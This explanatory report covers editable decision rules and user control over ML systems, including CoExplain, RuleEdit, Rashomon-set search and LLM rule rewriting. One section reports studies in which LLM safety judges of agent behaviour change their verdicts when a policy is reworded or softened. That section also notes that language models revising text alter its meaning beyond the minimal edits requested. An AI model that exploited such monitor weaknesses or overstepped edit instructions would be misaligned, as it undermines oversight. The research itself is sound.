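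Their main example is a bank that uses a trained model to approve loans. An explanation program summarises the model's behaviour in rules, one of which approves applicants who are over 26, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. A user changes 26 to 30. The system stores the old rule, the new rule and an instruction for dealing with applicants who fall between the two. When a 28-year-old applies and the model approves the loan, the overlay changes the applicant's age to 25 in the data and runs the model again. If the model now rejects the application, the overlay returns the rejection. Similarly, if the manager lowered her limit from 500 to 430, an overlay could change a claim for 450 to 501 before running the model.

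The rules are only a summary, and the model takes many other facts into account, so changing the applicant's age alone tests whether age was what mattered. Simply rejecting everyone between 26 and 30 would skip this test. If the model would approve this applicant even at 25, perhaps because of an excellent repayment history, the overlay can let the approval stand. Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. Under a hard constraint, the user's rule decides regardless of the model's answer, as the law might require.

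They tested both versions on four standard datasets, with corrections from a simulated user whose rules came from the complete data. When the model had a reasonable amount of training, the soft version was usually more accurate, but the hard version did better on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules determine who has won. When the researchers trained the model on only 2 per cent of the data, the soft version soon fell behind a method that retrained on newly labelled cases, while the hard version soon overtook that method. This makes sense, since running a model again on an altered case is only informative if the model has learned something. Relying on the model in this way also means that the user influences the decision under a soft constraint but does not control it. Someone who sets a minimum age of 30 and later finds a 28-year-old among the approvals may feel ignored.

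The substitutions can also be odd. If the user changes the required degree from a master's to a doctorate, the overlay presents applicants with doctorates to the model as having master's degrees, and those with master's degrees as having some other qualification picked at random. The method also assumes that the summary rules put the model's cutoffs in roughly the right places and that the user's edits don't conflict. Its major advantage for control is that the user can easily undo an edit by deleting the stored rule, which leaves the original model as it was.

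A more recent design averages the outputs of the user's rules and the model. Lee and Teo's *RuleEdit* describes a system for assessing how well people move after a stroke. A neural network evaluates features such as how fully a patient raises a hand to the mouth, and gives a probability for each of three ratings. Three simple rules each apply two thresholds to a single measurement of the movement to produce their own three probabilities. The system averages the four sets of probabilities, with equal weight by default, and chooses the rating with the highest average. A therapist can move the thresholds in a rule, but the network stays frozen.

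This makes the user's rule one vote among several. Suppose the expenses software worked this way, and the network gave a claim of 450 a 20 per cent probability of needing review. Two other rules give it 30 and 40 per cent. The manager has just lowered her own limit to 430, so her rule gives it 90 per cent. The average is 45 per cent, and the software pays the claim. Her edit has raised the average without changing the decision. She can see, change and reverse her rule, but the rule does not determine by itself whether a claim is reviewed.

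By default, an edit in RuleEdit applies only to the patient for whom the therapist made it. Lee and Teo's results support this restriction. Edits improved performance on the patient in question by 11.5 per cent with one version of the interface and by 36.4 per cent with another, while updates across patients produced a gain of 2.4 per cent and a loss of 5.1 per cent. The manager's limit of 95 similarly fitted three particular claims and little else. The sizes of the effects in RuleEdit are uncertain because the patients' data came from only 15 stroke survivors.

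### Rules in plain language

Many rules have no thresholds to train. A teacher may ask for "a clear argument with relevant evidence", and a manager may tell the software to query "anything that looks excessive". A language model can adjust such a rule by rewriting it. This is convenient and needs no special machinery, but the model rewrites the whole text each time and may change parts nobody asked it to change.

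That can happen even with a structured rule. Chen and colleagues gave a language model a decision tree for predicting incomes, in a strict computer format, and asked it to improve the tree's accuracy with minimal changes. The model changed six of the seven thresholds and added two questions. The prompt allowed both kinds of change, but the result is hard to call minimal. One change may have had no effect, because if the data record investment gains only as 0 or 1, "more than 0.5" and "more than 0" pick out the same people. Another change is easier to miss and potentially worse. One branch of the new tree uses the name "hours-per-week" for a criterion that the original tree, and the rest of the new one, call "working-hours". A program that looks up criteria by name might not find "hours-per-week".

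A computer can at least list these differences in a structured rule, but there is no such list for prose, and people may trust a request to "just fix the grammar". Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested this kind of request on essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021 and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave three language models the original drafts and the same feedback, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar only, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

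To measure changes in meaning, they converted each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. The models' revisions moved the essays much further than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. One student had written "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar edit removed "perhaps" and added a condition, that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit also changed the student's reason from the benefits not outweighing the drawbacks to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

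These were essays, not decision rules, and embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. The models had also received feedback about content and may have acted on it despite being told to correct only the grammar. Still, changes like those in that one sentence would matter in a rule, because removing "perhaps" turns a matter for judgement into a requirement and adding "until" creates an exception.

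An explicit instruction to preserve the meaning may help. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) included one when asking language models to polish claims from academic texts. The people who checked the results agreed that the meaning rarely changed, but they disagreed about which claims had changed. The manager would have to find the rare bad edit by comparing two similar sentences, and might still miss it.

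### Same meaning, different decisions

Rewriting a rule can also cause trouble when its meaning stays the same, because if a language model applies the rule, its decisions may depend on the phrasing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this for models that read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then return a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". These models work much like software that reads a claim together with the manager's rule.

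They kept the records fixed and rewrote the policy. Some rewrites only changed the sentence structure, or replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three annotators checked that each of these rewrites preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and implied threshold. Because a language model may give different answers even to an identical prompt, the researchers also ran the original policy several times and subtracted that variation:

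> excess flips = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change on a rerun

For four small, cheap models of the kind companies might use for routine checks, the excess was as high as 9.1 per cent. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four. In the manager's office, this would be like changing "review claims of 500 or more, except rail passes" to "rail passes are exempt; review other claims of 500 or more" and finding that some claims now received a different decision.

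Deliberate changes had much larger effects. Weng and colleagues compared a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks but softened the wording, for example from "must not" to "should avoid", or from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, almost all of them from "unsafe" to "safe". Words like "any" and "significant" therefore work as thresholds without being numbers. If a tidier version of the manager's rule replaced "any missing receipt" with "significant gaps in the paperwork", her rule would become more lenient, but a list of changed numbers would not show it.

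The figure of 9.1 per cent probably overstates what an ordinary office would see. By design, half the cases drawn from the larger of the two test collections were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of that collection as a whole. The rate also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, changed its verdicts no more often after the equivalent rewrites than on a rerun. Of the verdicts it did change, 31 per cent were on clear cases under rewrites that preserved the meaning. Weng and colleagues count these against the model, but given the rerun rate, the wording may not have caused them.

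Negation seems particularly difficult. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared positive and negative wordings of requirements for customer-support conversations, and found that negative wording reduced agreement far more in Korean than in English. In one case the model's written reasoning correctly identified the relevant behaviour, but the model then applied the negative rule the wrong way round and reached the wrong verdict. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the error.

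A model may also fail to respond when the rule does change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the meaning of the criterion for judging the answers. Every verdict should have reversed too, but only 16.8 per cent did for answers written by the model Gemma, and 32.2 per cent for answers written by LLaMA. Some of the new criteria may not have been exact reversals, since another language model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, the result suggests that the manager could rewrite her rule and get mostly the same decisions as before, because the model was relying on its own idea of a reasonable claim.

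Neither the words nor the model's reasoning reliably shows a change, so it helps to look at cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model two versions of a policy and asks for three short scenarios that comply with one but violate the other. For the switch to "no valid receipt", the model might invent a taxi fare with a blurred photograph, and the manager could immediately decide whether to stop it. She would also need to swap the versions and run the prompt again, because a rewording can let claims through as well as stop them. The quality of the scenarios depends on the model, so failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence than finding one.

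## How the adjusted rule is kept close to the user's

A system that trained only on past cases would have no reason to leave any of the manager's rule in place. Her question about receipts would survive if it helped to predict errors and disappear if it didn't. CoExplain therefore counts distance from the user's rule against a new rule, along with the new rule's mistakes. Chen and colleagues combine these in one number, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

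> L = L_data + λb × L_behaviour + λt × L_topology

L_data measures how far the network's answers are from the correct answers on past cases. L_behaviour measures how far the new rule's answers are from those of the user's rule, whether or not the user's rule was right. Both use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the target answer. If the target answer is "review" and the model gives it 90 per cent, the loss is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at 50 per cent and 2.30 at 10 per cent, so confident disagreement is penalised far more than doubt.

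L_topology concerns the shape of the tree and depends on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into another. The weights λb and λt set how much the two kinds of closeness matter, and setting a weight to zero removes its term.

Gradient descent cannot use edit distance directly, because a program calculates it by comparing two finished trees and it changes only in whole steps. Gradient descent cannot train a tree directly for the same reason. CoExplain therefore uses a separate model to predict the edit distance from the network's weights and biases. The prediction changes smoothly as they change, so gradient descent can use it. The system also redraws the tree at each training step so it can check the prediction against the real distance.

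In the published formula, L_topology is the squared difference between the predicted and the real distance. It penalises inaccurate predictions but not distance itself, so it would be zero for a tree ten edits away from the user's if the model correctly predicted ten. To bring the tree closer to the user's, training must also reduce the predicted distance. Chen and colleagues clearly intend this, since they describe the term as a way to keep the two trees similar, but the formula omits it.

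### One edit, or 45 changed decisions

The manager might care about either kind of closeness, and they can disagree. Suppose her office handled these 1,000 claims last year (the numbers are invented):

| Amount of claim | Receipt attached | Receipt missing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 520 | 60 |
| 100 to under 430 | 260 | 30 |
| 430 to under 500 | 45 | 5 |
| 500 or more | 70 | 10 |

Her rule sends 115 of the claims to review, made up of 80 large claims and 35 smaller claims of 100 or more without a receipt. Lowering the threshold for large claims from 500 to 430 is a single edit that sends 45 more claims to review, all with receipts. Lowering it to 100 would also be a single edit, but it would change 305 decisions.

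Now suppose the system redraws her tree to ask about the receipt first. If the receipt is missing, the limit is 100, and if it is attached, the limit is 500. This changes none of the tree's decisions, but it takes at least two edits, because the system has to remove the question about 500 from the top of the tree and add it back lower down.

Edit distance suits a manager who has to read the rule, explain it, or find the part she wants to change. Even a harmless rearrangement can make the rule harder for her to follow. One CoExplain user was confused when the system suggested swapping age and cholesterol, because this changed the order he had chosen. The number of changed decisions matters more to the colleagues who file the claims and to whoever has to read 45 more claims. But a count based on last year's claims can be misleading if this year's are different.

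Another user objected that the system had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from a rule about house prices. Neither measure isolates this kind of change. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), a study of collections of similarly accurate trees, compares trees by the set of features they use, as well as by edit distance and predictions. When compared by features, the redrawn tree and the rule with the limit of 430 are both identical to the manager's rule, but a rule that uses "first-time supplier" is not.

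### What the sliders do

CoExplain's users set the two weights with sliders, one for similar predictions and one for similar structure. The effect is easier to see with a cruder version of the loss that counts whole claims and edits:

> score = mistakes + λb × changed decisions + λt × edits

Suppose the manager's rule makes 60 mistakes in the 1,000 claims, counting both the claims with errors that it pays and the sound claims that it stops. A limit of 430 would stop 45 more claims, of which 30 contain errors and 15 are sound, so it would make 45 mistakes. Her own rule scores 60, since it involves no changes. With λb at 0.2 and λt at 1, the new limit scores 45 + 9 + 1 = 55, so the system proposes it. With λb at 0.5, the new limit scores 68.5, so the system keeps her rule.

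The behaviour term penalises all 45 changed decisions, including the 30 that correct an error. This is in a sense intended, because the user asked for similar behaviour whether or not it was right. But a high setting therefore discourages changes to her mistakes as well as to her correct decisions. The redrawn tree scores at least 62, so it would never be chosen, even if she would have found it clearer.

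People in Chen and colleagues' study used the sliders in opposite ways. One turned structural similarity to the minimum because he saw no need for the system to stick to his structure. Another turned both sliders up because he or she wanted the system to keep using a particular attribute. Raising both sliders is an indirect way to ask for one attribute, since it also discourages every other change.

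A slider of this kind sets a penalty for changing decisions but does not limit how many can change. The manager cannot use it to say "change no more than 20 decisions", because a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh the penalty. A designer who wanted a limit could count the changed decisions in each proposal and discard any that exceeded the limit.

### Locks and penalties

Sometimes the manager wants to protect one part of the rule. If she locks her limit of 500, CoExplain freezes the two biases that store it, so training cannot change them.

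The lock keeps the number fixed but does not guarantee the decisions that she associates with it. Structural training could still add a question about first-time suppliers, and a claim for 450 from a new café would then go to review even though the limit is still 500. In the invented office, the lock also rules out a change that would have avoided 15 mistakes. That may be acceptable for one number, but Chen and colleagues warn that freezing whole branches can be too restrictive and lead to low accuracy.

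For restricted branches they prefer a soft penalty, which makes an edit there count for more in the edit distance. Suppose an edit to the limit of 500 counts as 20 edits instead of one, with λt at 1 and λb at zero. Lowering the limit to 430 would now score 45 + 20 = 65, which is worse than 60, so the limit stays. But if next year's audit showed that the change would avoid 30 mistakes, the limit would move. The penalty allows a change that the manager might well accept if she saw the evidence, so it doesn't guarantee that the branch will stay the same. If a button says "protect" but only applies a penalty, the manager may reasonably think that she has locked the branch.

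### Closeness and accuracy in the CoExplain study

Chen and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of how closeness to the user's rule trades off against accuracy. They created a mismatch between what participants knew and what the system had learned by giving participants a guideline rule drawn from one part of each dataset and training the network on another part. The income and heart disease datasets were split by gender, and the house price dataset by the age of the house. One group could only read the system's tree, one edited rules by hand, and one edited them with CoExplain's suggestions.

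| | Accuracy on the system's part of the data | Accuracy on the guideline part | Edits away from the guideline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 78.9% | 49.5% | 13.74 |
| Editing by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% | 3.13 |
| Editing with CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% | 6.64 |

The people who edited by hand stayed closest to the guideline rule and lost the most accuracy on the system's data. CoExplain's users finished about twice as many edits away and recovered roughly half of that loss. They did at least as well on the guideline data, so the extra edits don't seem to have taken them further from it in any way that hurt. (The overall effect of the interface on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant, although it varied between datasets.)

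These figures measure closeness to the user's rule only indirectly. The distances were measured from the guideline rule, which participants could depart from, rather than from the rules they wrote themselves. Accuracy doesn't show how many decisions changed, since a new rule can decide many cases differently and be right more often. Users also chose their own slider settings, so the experiment tested CoExplain as a whole and doesn't show how much a particular setting reduces accuracy.

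### Choosing among equally good rules

CoExplain starts from the user's rule and limits how much training can change it. A system could instead start from the data, collect many rules of nearly equal accuracy, and pick one that uses the criteria the person cares about. This is possible because, for many datasets, many different models fit about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose performance is close to the best. *VAR* (2025), a paper on tools for exploring these sets, cites theoretical work that attributes large ones to noise in the data and says that several equally good models are inevitable when data are finite. Data from an office whose auditors disagree about what counts as an error would be very noisy.

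Tsuchiya and Baba (2025), in *The Effect of Presetting Decision-Making Criteria by Humans on AI Reliance*, built a decision aid on this idea. Participants used student profiles to predict grades. They first chose the features that seemed most important, and the system showed them the prediction of a model from the Rashomon set that fitted those criteria. According to Tsuchiya and Baba's Japanese abstract, participants repeated this with different criteria and then made the final prediction themselves. The researchers wanted an alternative to two other approaches. Asking people to approve or reject a recommendation can encourage them to rely on the system too much, and asking them to predict first without help is demanding when the case is complicated. They found that testing several sets of criteria led to more balanced reliance on the AI.

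With this method, people supply the criteria, usually the part of a rule they know best, and the numbers come from the data. It is weaker as a way of keeping a rule one's own, because the model may combine the criteria in ways the user would dislike. For example, a rule for expenses might count a missing receipt only above 900. The study measured reliance, but not whether people could predict or defend the model behind the answer.

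Users who can try again may also be tempted to search for criteria that give the answer they want. They may find a respectable set, because models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about a particular student. Trying several sets is useful if it shows that the case is uncertain, but not if the user stops at the first result they like.

For a standing rule, the system would need to search the set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that lists trees from best to worst, up to a cutoff:

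> cutoff = best tree's loss × (1 + ε)

Here ε is the tolerance, and a lower loss is better. A system could go down this list and stop at the first tree that uses only the amount and the receipt, which would give the manager the most accurate tree that uses her criteria. Suppose the loss counts only mistakes, the best tree makes 40 and ignores receipts, and the best tree with her criteria makes 45. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the cutoff is 44 mistakes and the system finds no tree with her criteria. With 15 per cent, the cutoff is 46 and it finds one. So whether the system finds a matching rule can depend on a tolerance that she never sees.

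### How often there is a choice

The essay *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that very different models perform similarly on a wide variety of datasets, and that very simple models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy problems with tabular data. If so, the manager has a good chance of getting a rule that performs well and stays close to their own.

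Recent counts are more mixed. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports the number of near-optimal decision trees for 14 datasets. One dataset has about 3.5 million and another has 140,517, but four have fewer than ten, including Credit with two and Bank with one. Even a large total may offer little choice, because thousands of trees could use the same criteria with slightly different thresholds.

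The count also depends on which models a researcher is willing to include. The PRAXIS paper finds 22 trees for Adult, a standard income dataset. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) considers a broader range of models and finds a very large Rashomon set for the same dataset. Most of the linear models its researchers sampled at random for Adult fell inside the set, even at a strict tolerance. For German Credit, a loan dataset, a substantial share fell outside even at the loosest tolerance they tried.

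Sometimes only complicated models qualify. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), a model qualified if its squared error was within 15 per cent of the best model's. For California house prices, 16 models qualified, all of them versions of gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. Even with this fairly generous tolerance, someone who wanted a model they could read as a single chart would have found none.

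The criteria themselves can also be indispensable. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* examined data on who would use a coupon for a bar. In all the well-performing trees, the two most important features recorded how often a person already went to bars. A user who wanted to ignore those features would have had to accept a noticeably worse rule. A dashboard described in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) shows the three most important features of every model in a set. The manager could use it to check whether receipts matter in any of the models before she insists on keeping that criterion.

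Both kinds of search result can be wrong. A search may miss suitable trees if it tries only a few thresholds for each criterion, say 250, 500 and 1,000. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) found in *ArborEnum* that coarse thresholds can hide many trees and even important features, and they developed a method that works with the full range of values. Models may also look equally accurate because the test was small. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, used 30 to 36 trees that each got 35 of 50 test cases right. That was enough to give participants advisers with similar records, but that score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties in percentage terms. An office choosing a permanent rule would want a much larger test.

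### Close to which rule?

All the measures in CoExplain start from what the user wrote, and she may have written it badly. The limit of 500 may be a guess, or her criteria may have changed since she typed it. In March, the limit of 95 was closer to her text than the weekly total but further from what she wanted. Chen and colleagues accept that users may contribute incomplete, biased or mistaken rules, and hope that the system's use of data will correct some of them. The similarity settings work against this, because a user who is confident and wrong is likely to turn them up.

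The starting point also moves, because CoExplain's sliders compare each proposal with the user's current tree, and a proposal becomes the current tree once she accepts it. One participant's first rule for predicting incomes was 66.02 per cent accurate, and the system made four edits that raised this to 71.77. He accepted them and made changes of his own, which lowered the accuracy to 68.64. After two more rounds of suggestions, he accepted a final tree at 73.77 per cent. The sliders compared each proposal with the tree he had just edited, so they did not limit how far his final tree could differ from his first. He was editing throughout and may have been happy with every step. But CoExplain's users accepted about 90 per cent of the system's edits, and someone who accepts small changes that readily could end up with a very different tree without noticing.

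Suppose the expenses software proposes a slightly lower limit each month, and each proposal changes 15 decisions in 1,000. After three approvals, the limit is 430, and the manager has agreed to 45 changes that she might have questioned if she had seen them together. After a year, up to 180 decisions in 1,000 could differ from those of her original rule, or fewer if later steps undo earlier ones.

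Comparing each proposal with an older version of the rule, as well as the current one, would expose this if the comparison measured how many decisions change. Edit distance wouldn't work, because the latest rule is still one edit away from the original however many times the limit has moved. The older version should be one that the manager wrote or has reconsidered as a whole, and it shouldn't update whenever she clicks "accept". It shouldn't stay fixed for ever either, because she may have good reasons for no longer believing in the rule she started with.

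## Explanations that users can edit and preview

The manager can compare versions of her rule only if the software shows them to her, and comparing them is of little use unless she can then change the rule. Many explanation tools offer only a read-only explanation, which shows users how a system decides but doesn't let them change it. If the screen shows that the limit is now 430 and she thinks this is too strict, she can only overrule the system's decisions one claim at a time or complain. An editable explanation changes the system when the user rewrites it. If she replaces 430 with 480, a claim for 450 will go through the next day.

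### Explaining corrections back to the system

People could edit machine-made rules long before researchers began to treat such rules as explanations. *Talking Back*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, describes Query-by-Browsing, a 1994 database tool. The user marked some records as wanted and others as unwanted, and the program worked out a query that separated them. A 1998 version showed the program's rule in a table, where the user could change parts of it, such as the threshold in a "greater than" condition. The 2001 paper that introduced the term "interactive machine learning" described a system in which the user and the program built a decision tree together.

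*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) concerns systems that learn from one person's behaviour, such as handwriting recognisers. What such a system learns works as a program that nobody wrote, and the user may need to debug it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out a method in which the system explains how it made each prediction and the user explains any correction back to it. In the evaluation, this increased people's understanding of the system by 52 per cent, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

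A correction that includes a reason gives the system information that a correction without one does not. Suppose the software stops a claim for 900 from a new supplier, and the explanation mentions only the supplier. The manager agrees with the decision, but because of the amount. If she can only mark decisions right or wrong, she has to mark this one right, and the system may count that as support for a criterion she dislikes. Dix and colleagues describe the same response from an expert who accepts a model's output but not its reason. If she could edit the explanation, she could delete the supplier from the rule, and the claim would still go to review.

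Some tools let the user adjust the explanation without affecting any decision. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many rules may fit a single decision by a model. The user ranks a few of these rules, and the program infers how much she cares about each criterion, about short rules, and about rules that cover many cases. It then shows her the explanations she is likely to prefer. If the manager ranked the rules about receipts highest, the software would explain more of its decisions in terms of receipts but stop the same claims as before. This is a reasonable way to make explanations more useful to her, but she might easily think she had given receipts more weight in the decisions.

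### What CoExplain puts on the screen

In CoExplain, a user's edits can change the system's decisions, because the program builds a new neural network from the tree she draws. Chen and colleagues considered showing the rules as program code, but people in a pilot found a flowchart more intuitive. The user puts an attribute in a box and types a threshold beside it. Below her tree and its own, the system shows each tree's accuracy on the training data and the number of cases it gets right. She can also click a button to run her tree on a separate set of test cases.

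For the manager's rule, the log of edits might contain only the line "update 500 to 430", with 940 correct decisions under her tree and 955 under the system's. She would know what the system wanted to change and roughly what she stood to gain, but not that the gain of 15 came from stopping 30 claims with errors and also 15 sound ones, or which of her colleagues had filed the sound ones. The accuracy figure may also be too high, since the system chose 430 to fit the same data.

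The option to accept only part of a proposal gives the manager more control than a single "accept" button, but the parts may depend on each other. The system might have raised the general limit to 550 only because it was also adding a question about first-time suppliers. If she accepted the higher limit but declined the question, she would have a rule the system never proposed, and the figure under the system's tree would not describe it. She would need to recheck the figure under her own tree after the change.

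### The experiment with 43 students

The 43 people in Chen and colleagues' main experiment were students aged 19 to 30 from 18 fields of study. Fifteen only read the system's tree, 14 edited it by hand with an accuracy indicator, and 14 edited it with CoExplain's help. Every student worked on all three tasks (incomes, house prices and heart disease) in random order.

The researchers based the guideline rule and the system's network on different parts of each dataset to imitate people whose textbook knowledge doesn't match the real cases they meet. The size and kind of mismatch varied between tasks. Houses under and over 50 years old had quite different features but similar proportions of high prices. In the heart disease data, men and women had fairly similar measurements but considerably different rates of the disease. A rule that suited one sex could therefore misjudge the risk for the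 other, even if its criteria were sensible.

Each task had 20 cases. Students in the two editing groups could revise their rules before making a prediction. All the students then predicted what the AI would decide, first without its tree on the screen and then with it. Afterwards they saw the AI's decision and the correct answer. The instructions reminded them to predict the AI's answer and not to give their own. This table shows the percentage of the AI's decisions that they predicted correctly:

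| | Incomes, without tree | Incomes, with tree | House prices, without tree | House prices, with tree | Heart disease, without tree | Heart disease, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 66.6 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Editing by hand | 80.6 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| Editing with CoExplain | 81.4 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 93.9 |

Both editing groups did significantly better than the readers and did not differ significantly from each other. The students' ratings of their own understanding of the AI's decisions followed a similar pattern. On a scale from −3 to 3, the readers averaged 0.31, the hand editors 1.69, and CoExplain's users 1.36.

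### Predicting a rule of one's own

Seeing the tree raised the students' score for house prices by only 0.3 points, which is odd because the trees in this study agreed with their networks about 97 per cent of the time. Anyone who followed each house through the tree should have predicted almost every decision, and the students had passed a short test on reading such trees. One student complained that having more bedrooms led to a low price at the end of a branch, when it should have led to a high one. Another noticed which attributes came up most often and concentrated on those. Probably many of them could read the tree but relied on their own ideas about houses when it looked wrong.

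The editors had an easier task, because each was predicting a model based on a rule they had written. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it". A student who drew a tree with only one question could have predicted it perfectly without learning anything about houses. Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' better understanding to the generation effect, in which people learn material better by producing it than by reading it. That may be part of the explanation, but the editors' models also fitted what they already believed, while the readers' model often contradicted the guideline they had just studied. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have asked editors to predict a model that someone else had edited, or given readers a model that agreed with the guideline.

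This objection matters less for the manager, who needs to predict only her own edited rule. Comparing the two editing groups is more informative for her, because CoExplain's users had rules that were partly the system's work. They still predicted their rules' decisions about as well as the hand editors did. The one sizeable gap was on heart disease without the tree, where CoExplain's users scored 84.4 per cent and the hand editors 89.2. This could be chance, since CoExplain's users did slightly better on incomes. But with only 14 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of understanding. The scores without the tree are also closer to the manager's usual situation, in which a colleague asks her in the corridor whether a claim will go through.

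The experiment also didn't test people rewriting an explanation they had received from the system, which is what the term "editable explanation" most naturally suggests. Both editing groups first wrote their own rule, starting from the guideline. Only the readers started with the tree of a network trained on the system's data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who start from the AI's rules might be biased towards its suggestions. The manager starts from the AI's rules whenever the software presents her with a finished proposal, and she might understand it less well than a rule she had started herself.

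### What the other measures compare

The different starting points also affect how to read the accuracy figures. AI help recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing lost on the system's own data. "Lost" is slightly misleading, because the hand editors replaced the model with rules based on different data, and on that data they did much better than the untouched model. The manager's better choice would depend on whether next year's claims looked more like the ones the system had learned from or the ones she had in mind.

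AI help also doubled the distance from the guideline. Chen and colleagues treat closeness to the guideline as alignment with what the user wanted. However, by that measure, a student who copied the guideline without thinking would count as better aligned than one who rejected it and wrote a rule she could defend. So the larger distance doesn't show that CoExplain's users gave up more of their own ideas.

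CoExplain's users spent less time editing than people who edited by hand (an average of 3.36 minutes against 7.18), made fewer edits (9.00 against 14.05) and needed fewer rounds of revision (1.59 against 3.62). Some of the time difference may be due to the hand editors having to explain their choices aloud, since they appear to be the same 14 students who took part in the earlier rule-writing study, which required this. Even so, the smaller number of edits suggests that CoExplain's help saved work.

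It is harder to tell whether the students also lost something by doing less. According to the theory of psychological ownership, people come to feel that a thing is theirs partly by putting effort into it, so saving time might have weakened that feeling. The questionnaire couldn't detect this because it didn't cover whether students felt that the rule was theirs or that they were in control of it. It covered whether they knew the subject, found the tools easy to use, agreed with the suggestions, found the rules easy to understand and could anticipate the AI's behaviour. Chen and colleagues say that students accepted new thresholds without losing ownership, but they base this on remarks in the interviews.

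### What an acceptance rate can hide

The acceptance rate for CoExplain's edits was 89.74 per cent. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that most people found the suggestions controllable and well aligned with their rules, but people who deferred to the system would also have accepted most of its edits. The students' remarks include examples of both reasons for accepting. One student noticed that the new thresholds were close to the old ones. A pharmacy student accepted a threshold for maximum heart rate because they were unfamiliar with the usual numbers. Another gave up a simple rule for a complicated one because "I think the AI will just give me a better one".

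A fourth student, whose house-price rule repeatedly lost the question about age, decided to follow the AI and see what happened. There was also some resistance. One student trusted the system less on house prices, a familiar subject, than elsewhere, and another thought that a large change to the cholesterol threshold was wrong. (The pharmacy student also came to agree with the AI that age was not a strong factor, which could be learning or persuasion.)

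Deferring to the system can make sense, for example when someone who knows nothing about heart rates accepts a number that comes from hundreds of patients. But a person who accepts every suggestion will also accept the bad ones, and nobody can detect this from the overall acceptance rate without knowing which suggestions were bad.

The first half of Lee and Teo's RuleEdit study concerned individual predictions, not edits to rules. Nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 other health workers and students watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the movement. They then saw the AI's rating, its confidence and the features that most influenced that rating, and gave a final rating. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in ten of every 14. In one condition, participants also saw a table that flagged disagreements between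 the AI and three simple rules.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 88.09% | 95.24% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 58.39% | 37.86% |
| Accuracy of the final ratings | 69.71% | 82.02% |

With ten correct ratings and four wrong ones, overall agreement with the AI works out at about 80 per cent without the flags and 79 per cent with them, but with the flags, people were much better at choosing when to agree. CoExplain's 89.74 per cent could likewise come from people who chose their edits well or from people who hardly looked at them. Researchers could test this by including a few suggestions that make the rule worse and counting how many people accept them.

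The flags may have worked so well because the rules behind them were good. The three rules together had an overall score of 0.91, while the two networks scored 0.83 and 0.81, so when they disagreed, the rules were probably right more often than not. But Lee and Teo chose the rules by their performance on held-out cases, so they may score lower on new patients. If a manager's old rule and a proposed one were both poor, flagging their disagreements would help her less.

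### What the previews in RuleEdit added

In the second half of the study, the same participants edited the system. They could correct ratings they disagreed with, and each made six edits to rules across three cases in each of two conditions. Before committing an edit, they saw a preview of what it would do. The preview showed the projected change in performance in both conditions, and in one it also included a map of the edit's effect on how cases were grouped.

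The software makes the map by reducing the network's internal representation of each recording, a long list of numbers, to a point on a flat chart. Recordings with similar representations should appear close together. The chart also marks the centre of each group of ratings. A therapist could compare the charts from before and after the edit to see whether the patient's new rating matched those of similar patients.

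The gain on the patient concerned was 36.38 percentage points with the map and 11.50 without it. Therapists and less experienced participants showed much the same pattern. Both conditions had a preview, so these results show the benefit of a fuller preview over a simpler one, but not how much better either was than no preview.

The larger gain also depended on how poorly the system had done before, since an edit to a rule that already worked well would have had much less to improve. For performance to rise by an average of 36.38 points, it must have averaged 63.62 per cent or lower beforehand, well below the networks' usual scores. This fits Lee and Teo's choice of cases, which were ones that the AI had got wrong or that the participant disagreed with.

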